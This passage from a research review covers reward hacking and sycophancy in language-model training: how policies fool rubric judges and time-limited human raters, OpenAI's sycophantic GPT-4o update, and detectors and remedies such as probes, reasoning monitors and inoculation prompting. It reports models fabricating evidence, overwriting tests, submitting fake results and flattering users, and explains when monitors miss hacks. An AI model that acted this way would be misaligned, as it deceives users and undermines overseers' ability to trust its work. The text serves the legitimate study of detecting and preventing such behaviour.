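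On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on faults, the disagreement was smaller. Among prompts where both panels had a majority verdict, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68%, while judges without it preferred the original on 57%. The evidence that training made the answers worse is therefore fairly good for the first set of prompts and weak for HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the two models' answers, which would have been the most useful check.

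The panel's scores of 79.4 to 81.3 against human experts came from a narrower task. The experts marked single criteria on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, making about 3,200 decisions in each subject. The scores support using the panel to apply a rubric, but they provide little evidence about whether its members can tell which of two whole answers is better.

The answers in that test also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these judges. GPT-4o mini, the weak training judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only a few points below the panel. Yet by the end of training against it, most of a policy's newly gained credit was false. Judges with similar scores on ordinary answers can therefore differ greatly in how well they grade answers optimized to score highly with them. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may share failures with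 the training judges.

### People can be fooled too

Human raters would have noticed the fake refusals, but policies can learn to fool people too. To measure this, researchers need tasks whose answers they know and the raters don't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

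The researchers trained their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people usually test a program on a few simple inputs.

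They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments, allowing three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes for each. The students could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. In all three settings, the raters approved more of the trained model's work, although its correctness had barely improved. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

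| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their own three to five tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of them, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first.

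Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code behind these results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

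Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer policy model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

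This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't affect the finding that the raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty set-up may also resemble some real requests, in which a model lacks the information for a good answer and is rewarded for a plausible one. Lyu and colleagues similarly saw hacking only on problems where honest attempts usually failed.

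The raters also had limited time and were wrong on about 40% of two-answer questions even before training, so people with more time might have been fooled less often. Still, without the answer key, the researchers would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and probably called it an improvement. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs themselves can make the same mistake.

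### Two failures at OpenAI

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and far more human feedback than any of these studies. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

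The update added a new source of reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results looked good in its standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could support their impression, and it released the update because users seemed to like it.

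These A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the training reward, so flattery could raise both the reward and the test results. In a first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company called its explanation an early assessment and has not shown how much each change contributed, so the episode is stronger evidence that the checks failed than of what caused the flattery.

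No metric alerted OpenAI to its models' habit of mentioning goblins either. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came to light after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. Nobody was alarmed until a later model, GPT-5.4, used the words even more.

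The investigators then found that the "Nerdy" persona produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the persona's reward favoured outputs that mentioned the creatures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the persona as in replies with it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced this spread by reusing model outputs that mentioned the creatures.

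Once someone had singled out the word "goblin", a program could count it and an audit could trace it to one reward, which made part of an open-ended task checkable. No single word identifies flattery in the same way. A program can easily count "Great question", but a reply can also flatter a business plan by giving its main risk one mild sentence near the end.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

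OpenAI's experience suggests that users like flattery, but the results of controlled studies are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies in three public datasets. A language model scored agreeableness, and two other models gave results in the same direction. The most common result in each dataset was a tie.

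When two replies differed in how agreeable they were, people more often preferred the more agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for which paid workers chose the more helpful reply. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study their different values.

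Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. It is more worrying when the user's claim is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The bias therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what they are asked to do. The datasets also contain different prompts and replies, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

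People who talk to an assistant may also rate it differently from people who compare two finished replies. Naveed and Fain (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4 mini by giving it different instructions. They assigned nearly 400 people to one version each, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to be objective was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

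Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the two openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Using ratings like these as the reward would push a model away from blunt disagreement but might not push it towards ever more flattery. The accuracy test didn't involve the participants, so these results don't show that they preferred false answers.

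In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Even when people answer honestly, their choice of assistant can therefore be a poor measure of how useful its advice is.

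### Why more raters can make the verdict worse

When ratings are unreliable, the obvious response is to collect more of them. This works if each person's error is independent. Suppose that raters compare a flattering reply about a business plan with a candid one, and each gives a number for how much better the flattering reply is. With n raters, the average is

average rating = true difference + shared bias + average of individual errors

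Averaging shrinks only the last term. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 1/√n.

Let the flattering reply truly be worse by 0.5 points, and let the pleasure of praise add 0.8 points to everyone's rating. The expected average is −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, so the worse reply appears to be better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching the wrong verdict grows with the number of raters:

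| Raters | Standard error | Chance that the average favours the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

With 25 raters, the measured advantage is 1.5 standard errors, which most researchers would call inconclusive. With 100 raters, it is three standard errors, and they would confidently report that users prefer the flattering reply. That would be true, but a developer who treated it as evidence of better advice would train the model to give worse advice. These numbers are invented, but the measurement will favor the worse reply whenever the raters' shared bias toward it is larger than the true difference in quality.

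The same arithmetic applies to LLM judges. Running a judge 100 times on the same pair averages out the randomness in its verdicts but not its preference for praise. Adding judges from other companies helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

Measures of disagreement between raters don't reveal a shared bias either, because a shared bias leads raters to agree. These measures also combine disagreements that have different causes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that raters may disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they have different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes rate replies without having any real preference between them, in which case averaging the ratings can't recover one.

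*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions. Averaging across raters will reduce the error from tiredness if it affects them at random, but giving every rater only three minutes to check a long argument, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, may push them all towards the same mistake.

### Looking for a better gold signal

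A developer who suspects a shared bias needs a measurement that doesn't contain it. Delayed outcomes are a good option because flattery doesn't influence them. For example, the developer can check whether a business plan that received pleasant feedback eventually made or lost money.

Some evidence suggests that measuring outcomes can reveal harm that approval ratings miss. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. A satisfaction rating would not have measured that change, although people who are willing to repair a relationship may not go on to do it.

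Outcomes are slow to arrive, and many other things affect them. A good plan can fail because of a recession. People who receive candid feedback may also abandon their plans, leaving no profit or loss to compare. Outcomes also don't always distinguish one assistant from another. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four assistants in the quality of the final emails or in how often participants changed their opinions. A language model graded the emails, so even that outcome measure relied on a judge.

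Experts can spot some faults much sooner. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o before its release, and the company later said it should have paid closer attention. A reply that ignores cash flow would probably impress an accountant less than it would impress the plan's author. But experts can rate only a sample, and they help most where they can check the substance instead of relying on an impression. Where good experts disagree about the answer, a confident, well-written reply may sway them too.

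Mixed panels work best when only some people have the bias. In the example above, suppose that half the raters add 0.8 points for praise and half add nothing. The shared part of the bias falls to 0.4 and the expected average to −0.1, which has the right sign but is so close to zero that 100 raters would reach the wrong verdict about 16% of the time. Results for each group would be more informative than the overall average, because they would show that one half prefers the flattering reply and the other half the candid one. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment makes mixed panels look promising, but no panel can correct for a weakness that all its members have.

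Researchers can measure the bias directly by mixing in prompts whose right answers they already know and checking whether raters prefer pleasant replies that are wrong. Wen and colleagues used known answers in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages, each containing a claim they had labelled in advance, for example as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. They use the messages to test models, but the same messages could test raters or judges.

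If raters add 0.8 points for praise on the planted questions, a researcher can subtract 0.8 from the warmer reply's measured advantage on business plans. In the example, this turns +0.3 into −0.5, the true difference. The correction assumes that praise has the same effect on both kinds of question, which nobody can check without knowing the right answer about the business plan. If praise added only 0.2 points on business plans, a measured advantage of +0.3 would mean that the warmer reply was better by 0.1, and the correction would reject it.

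## Which warning signs carry over

When every available measure of quality may share the same bias, developers need other ways to notice reward hacking. Researchers have looked for signs in a model's outputs, its written reasoning, its internal activity and the probabilities it assigns to words, with much of this work done on coding tasks. How well a sign carries over to conversation depends mainly on what using it requires.

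| What the sign needs | On a coding task | On an open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| A gold signal | Scores on hidden tests fall behind scores on visible ones | A stronger judge's scores, or human ratings, fall behind the reward |
| A description of the hack | A reader finds stored answers or edited tests | A reader finds praise that the business plan doesn't deserve |
| Written reasoning | The notes discuss what the tests check | The notes discuss what the user wants to hear |
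| Internal activations | A classifier recognises the model's internal state while it cheats | The same classifier recognises its internal state while it flatters |
| Output probabilities | The policy has moved unusually far from its starting model | Replies written with and without the rubric stop becoming more alike |

### A gap between two scores

The simplest sign is a gap between the reward from an exploitable verifier and the reward from a secure one. EleutherAI tracks this gap during training in its coding testbed, which has exploitable verifiers for 26 types of exploit and one secure verifier. Even when both verifiers are programs, a gap doesn't always mean hacking. In one early run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had too few tests to catch.

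Rubric studies look for the same gap, but use a stronger judge or a panel of judges in place of the secure verifier. The gap won't reveal reward hacking if the policy fools both the training judge and the stronger judge or panel, as it did with the invented refusals.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports the most direct test of transfer. Its method makes controlled changes and checks whether the score responds to content or to something that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. They tried it in classic reinforcement learning environments, where experts had labelled 2,156 episodes, and on language models, where people had labelled 1,200 examples from four tasks.

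In the classic environments, 78.4% of the method's alarms were right (its precision), and it caught 81.7% of the hacks (its recall). On language models, its precision was 74.2% and its recall was 78.6%.

The results are close, but the classic environments were Atari games, simulated bodies learning to move, grid mazes and three custom environments, rather than mathematics or code. This list comes from an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). The earlier paper reports exactly the same precision and recall as the later one, but for a set of six detectors, none of which uses the later paper's controlled changes. The two sets of results being compared may therefore not come from quite the same method.

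Akter and colleagues report that one part of their approach, tracking the correlation between the proxy reward and the true score, transfers directly. In Shihab and colleagues' version, a detector calculates this correlation over windows of 50 time steps and raises an alarm when it falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. The true score is based on an objective that five experts agreed on for each environment, such as completing the game.

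The warning sign that transfers most easily requires a score independent of the reward model, which open-ended tasks lack. For example, no such score exists for an opinion on a business plan, and human ratings may share the reward model's bias towards praise.

The controlled changes can work without a true score, but Akter and colleagues had to redesign them for each domain. Someone has to know which features shouldn't matter, so the method only catches hacks that somebody has already thought of. Such a feature might be a physics bug in a robot simulation or the formatting of a chat reply. To look for flattery, researchers could delete the praise from a reply and see how far its score falls.

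### Finding the hack in the outputs

Sometimes a detector can work out what the hack is by comparing outputs. Deshpande and colleagues gave language models their coding transcripts either one at a time or in groups of up to ten, much as GRPO compares several responses to one prompt. The models received a general definition of reward hacking but not the researchers' list of 54 categories. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over hacked and honest transcripts.)

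Detection improved when more of the transcripts in a group contained no hack, probably because the model had more normal behaviour to compare the hack with. The approach may therefore work best early in training, before most transcripts contain the hack. The models were also worse at detecting hacks that depend on meaning than hacks visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both. This is discouraging for open-ended tasks, because whether praise is deserved depends almost entirely on meaning.

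The CHERRL study, which planted biases in judges, avoids part of this problem by comparing outputs over time. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log of prompts, rubrics, replies and total scores. The log doesn't show how much of each score came from the planted bonus. The agent compares early replies with late ones, guesses what the hack is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began. The researchers compared this agent with a simpler monitor that judges each training step on its own.

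| Run | Reference onset (step) | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors in dating the onset of hacking total 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. Most of that error comes from the format run, where the hack spread slowly and different versions of the onset rule gave onsets from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents also noticed the hacking in every run, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps.

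The simpler monitor missed all three medical runs, even when it had the scores. A warm closing line looks normal in a single reply and becomes suspicious only when nearly every reply has one.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can detect hacking on open-ended tasks without a gold signal and without knowing in advance what to look for. But each run had only one new habit to find, the planted bias. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The natural hacks that Mahmoud and colleagues recorded would be harder to find, because the policy received many small false credits of types that barely changed during training.

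### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and on coding tasks this reasoning often reveals a hack. In Thaman's benchmark of multi-step data and programming tasks, 72% of the hacking episodes from models with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that the program never loaded the model, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission under time constraints.

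In the rationales that Thaman quotes, models describe the hack as efficient or practical, not as cheating. A search for words such as "cheat" would miss these rationales, so a monitor has to recognise the plan itself. The other 28% of episodes contained no rationale, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss them.

Thaman could count those silent hacks because fixed rules detected them in the agents' command logs. Without such rules, a researcher who found flattery in 50 sets of reasoning notes on an open-ended task wouldn't know how many other replies were flattering but showed no sign of it in their notes.

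A comparable figure for flattery doesn't seem to exist, but there are reasons to expect a lower one. Copying an answer from a neighbouring folder takes several steps, which a model may plan in writing, but it can praise a business plan in its first sentence without preparation. The model's written reasoning may also be ambiguous. A remark that the user seems excited and needs encouragement could precede either flattery or a tactful, honest reply.

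Developers also have to be careful about training a model against a monitor of its reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that this can make the reasoning less informative. Their experiments include a chat task with flattery, but they turned reasoning off, so the results don't show whether the model's reasoning would have revealed the flattery.

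### Probes of internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Probes are promising for transfer between verifiable and open-ended tasks because a model might represent "this will satisfy the grader" the same way whether it is editing a test or praising a plan. If so, one probe could detect both, even though the outputs share almost no words.

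Probes work very well within code. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems. They built a detector that combined probes with simple features of the finished files. Given one hacked and one honest attempt at the same problem, the detector gave the hacked one the higher score 99.7% of the time.

Much of this success may depend on the kind of hack. On problems where the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98.2% of hacked attempts, and an ordinary chat reply contains no such distinct act. The training labels also mattered. On these problems, detectors that learned only from successful hacks were poor at recognising attempts in general, ranking a hacking attempt above an honest one between 13.3% and 65.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors that also learned from failed attempts managed 96.2% to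 99.8%. A researcher can label a failed attempt to rig a test by looking at the file, but it is much less clear what would count as a failed attempt to flatter.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used probes outside code in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit weak grading on harmless-looking tasks. They fine-tuned one version of each of three models on this data and another on ordinary instructions, and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. They tested the probes on versions trained on mixtures with 5 to 90% hacking data. The probes agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

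This result is promising, although the gold signal comes from a single judge. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels identify which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response was a hack. The probes may therefore have learned other differences between the versions. The test also covered only new mixtures of the same data, not transfer between different kinds of task.

Wong and colleagues come closer to comparing tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments: coding, medical chat and short biographies. In the coding environment, the model could overwrite the tests. In the chat environment, a leading question followed each patient's message. For example, a patient who smokes might ask whether smoking helps strengthen the gums. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient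 was wrong. In the biography environment, the reward gave extra weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts.

The researchers used the same probe design in all three environments but trained each probe on separate, related data. The biography probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack. A design that works on code can therefore be reused elsewhere, but testing a probe on prepared examples may greatly overstate how well it will work during the model's training.

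A weak probe might still be useful for monitoring a whole training run. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 biographies are hacks, and the probe catches 30% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 6 hacks and 49 honest biographies, so most of its alarms will be false. If the number of hacks rises to 400, it will flag 120 hacks and 30 honest biographies. The share of biographies it flags will rise from 5.5% to 15%, which a developer could notice. This only works if the probe's error rates stay the same while the model changes, and the drop from 68% to 30% is a reason to doubt that they will.

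A search found no study that trained a probe on a model's coding hacks and then measured how accurately the probe detected flattery or padding in the same model's replies, though two studies are similar.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 records of Qwen3.5-27B working on coding tasks, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They compared the model's activations in passages where it was hacking with those in passages where it declined to. The difference gave them a direction, a pattern of activity that grows stronger as the model moves towards a hack. Limiting activity along that direction reduced hacking both on code and on 400 natural-language examples from School of Reward Hacks.

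So the direction is probably related to hacking beyond code. But the language experiment measured the effect of changing the activations, not how well the activations distinguish a hack from an honest reply. A direction could influence flattery and still be too noisy to detect it. The researchers also used different thresholds for code and natural language, so a threshold set on code might be wrong for chat.

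In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested detectors across three tasks, which involved sycophancy, excessive length and the gaming of unit tests. Their detector, called an auditor, reads the activations of the reward model instead of the policy's. One language model learns to exploit the reward model while the auditor learns to recognise its exploits. They report that an auditor trained on either sycophancy or length worked on both, but detecting hacks in code required training on code.

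That result suggests a divide between code and conversation, at least for this kind of detector. But it mostly concerns transfer towards code, while a developer who has studied coding hacks needs transfer away from code. The sycophancy test also measured whether a model kept its correct answers when a user disagreed, so it covered flattery about facts more than flattery about someone's work.

### The policy's own probabilities

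Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign for open-ended tasks, the self-internalization gap, which doesn't require another model as a grader. It is based on the idea that a policy that is really learning what a rubric asks for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

At each check, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it:

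gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

Here p is the policy's probability, and the logarithms are averaged per token so that longer responses don't count for more. The gap is normally negative because the responses were written with the rubric in view. If the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns the rubric, the gap should move towards zero.

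In all four main training runs, the gap closely followed the reward from the panel of three leading models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell back. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward. The training reward did not provide the same warning, since it was still at or near its highest value at the end. Larger policies showed the same pattern, and a further check ruled out response length as the explanation.

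A high correlation is easier to get under the strong judges, where both measures rose throughout training. The turning points under the weak judges are more informative, but only two of the four runs used weak judges. A margin of 100 steps is also fairly wide, since the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench as early as step 200.

The gap is also a useful warning sign only if the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end, but judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers. The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. If a rubric for business plans gave points for encouragement, the gap could keep improving as the model learned to flatter.

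Nobody seems to have tested the gap on mathematics or code, where a task usually has tests or an answer key instead of a rubric. KL divergence also needs only output probabilities, so researchers can measure it on any task. But in the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, the point at which quality starts to fall depends on constants that they could estimate only with a gold signal. Without one, a developer can measure how far a policy has moved but can't tell whether quality has started to fall.

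### A test that would settle the matter

The environments that Wong and colleagues released would make a direct test fairly easy, because the same model learns to overwrite tests in one, agree with mistaken patients in another, and invent facts in the third. Researchers could train a probe on the hacks from each environment, fix its alarm threshold, and run it unchanged on the other two.

If the coding probe detected mistaken agreement almost as well as the probe trained on medical chat, that would be strong evidence that the sign carries over. If it did no better than a probe trained on something irrelevant, such as reply length, results from code would be little help in choosing a probe for conversation. The medical environment already includes a control for probes that react to any agreement. Half of its leading questions are correct, so such a probe would raise false alarms when the model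 agrees with a patient who is right.

Researchers could also run the same experiment with reasoning turned on. They could use the physician's answers to identify each case of mistaken agreement, then count how often the written reasoning contains a reason for it. That rate would be the missing counterpart to Thaman's 72%.

Both tests would still rely on medical questions with known answers. A further test should use requests for opinions, such as feedback on business plans, and include both good and bad plans so that some of the praise is deserved. People with relevant expertise would have to judge the replies without seeing the probe's scores. A probe that passed the medical tests but failed this one would be useful for catching agreement with factual errors, but developers could not rely on it to detect flattery about someone's work.

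## Which remedies carry over

Developers can respond to reward hacking by fixing the scoring, changing how training uses the score, or adjusting the trained model. Most experiments with these remedies used code or mathematics, but a few tested the same remedy on both verifiable and open-ended tasks.

### Repairing the check

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. On a checkable task, a developer can add hidden tests, move the test file out of the model's reach, or run each answer on altered inputs. This works well when a better checking program is available. In the train puzzles, a check that renamed the trains prevented almost all shortcuts.

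Developers can't grade open-ended tasks by writing a better program, so they turn to a stronger judge or a better rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge that gave much less false credit, but it could not correct a rubric that rewarded long lists.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method meant to repair the rubric before training starts. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who developed Rubric Dropout.) One language model writes a rubric for a prompt, and an attacker model then writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, if a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Once a judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response loses marks and a reviewer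 model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% without the loop. Accuracy rose by about 13 points on one set of mathematics questions, about 4 on each of the two chat sets, and only about 3 on the two coding sets, so the size of the gain didn't depend simply on whether tasks were checkable or open-ended. Most of the average gain disappeared when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed responses, with accuracy reaching 71.7%.

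Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 chat prompts, and their rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. They call this indirect evidence of less hacking, because the rubrics kept their lead when the benchmarks controlled for length and style. But GPT-4.1 judged the results, and it had also accepted the invented refusals. The loop has a similar weakness, because if the judge that confirms flaws favours flattery, it won't count flattery as a flaw and the rubric will never penalise it.

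Developers can also test a rubric before they use it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. A model writes a rubric for each task, and Claude Opus 5 writes an answer designed to score highly on it. The rubric fails if this answer makes unsupported claims and scores at least as well as an honest one. One task demanded the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents described no prevention trials. A rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave credit for "0.0%", and the dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, compared with 36 for the honest one.

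Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8 to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main comparison. On 45 harder tasks, the researchers told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence. Failure rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%, but only the last drop was statistically significant. Rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on the same 45 tasks. A good rubric is therefore possible when someone can list what an honest answer may claim, but this is much harder to do for an opinion on a business plan.

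### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

If a developer can't close the loophole, they can use a monitor to flag suspected hacks during training, then either penalize the flagged responses or leave them out of the update.

Researchers compared the two approaches in December 2025, using a coding environment much like the one from Wong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests. The model almost never did this before training, but after training with no remedy, it hacked on 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer kept hacking near zero, and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either remedy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

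The researchers then tried less accurate monitors, with three training runs for each:

- With a perfect monitor whose labels they had flipped until it was 90% accurate, one penalty run learned to hack, and hacking averaged 15% across the three.
- With a probe that was about 80% accurate during training, no penalty run learned to hack, but one discarding run did.
- With an LLM judge that was only about 50% accurate, the penalty still gave protection, but two of the three discarding runs learned to hack.

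Monitor accuracy poorly predicted whether models would learn to reward hack, but it better predicted the side effects, because models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems.

The LLM judge probably helped because it caught 85 to 95% of the hacks, despite its many false alarms. Suppose that a correct solution or an undetected hack earns 1 point and a detected hack earns nothing. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.1 points on average, and if it catches 60%, a hack earns 0.4. On hard problems where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, hacking would still pay at the lower detection rate. (This ignores false alarms, which also reduce the reward for honest work.)

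A monitor like Wong and colleagues' biography probe would fall well short of that standard. With a detection rate of about 30%, a model would still receive about 70% of the reward for a fabrication, on average.

Accuracy is also harder to define when people disagree about what counts as a hack. For specific criteria, the scores of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel suggest that about 80% accuracy may be realistic. Even on code, the judge Meek and colleagues used to label hacks had an F1 score of only 0.784 against human labels.

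Accuracy could be much lower on contested cases. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that decided whether an answer broke the rules. Claude Opus 5 decided that 33.3% of the answers did, compared with 66.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT flagged every answer that Claude flagged, so the two agreed on 26 of the 45 cases. If either was always right, the other was 58% accurate. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and in a separate check the verdicts matched human ones in 38 of 40 cases. But the models worked from written lists of forbidden claims, which a monitor for flattery would not have.

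The type of error matters too. Flipped labels are random, so a policy can't learn to exploit them. But if a monitor never flags mild praise, training can favour that kind of praise. Something similar happened on code. In the runs where hacking took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of them the responses grew unusually long, and the LLM judge was worse at spotting hacks in long responses. A monitor with 80% accuracy on flattery may therefore give less protection than one with 80% accuracy on test tampering.

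### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open. During training, the developer instructs the model to use the hack or tells it that the hack is acceptable, then removes the instruction afterwards. The developer hopes the model will associate the hack with the instruction and behave normally without it. The developer has to know roughly what the hack is to write the instruction.

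*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on code and flattery by fine-tuning models on prepared examples. The code examples returned exactly the outputs that the tests required. For flattery, the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem. They then measured how often the model agreed with users and praised them on other tasks. They conclude that instructing models to misbehave during training "improves test-time alignment". Because the divisor problems have checkable answers, the experiment mainly tests agreement with factual errors, though the measure of praise is closer to ordinary flattery.

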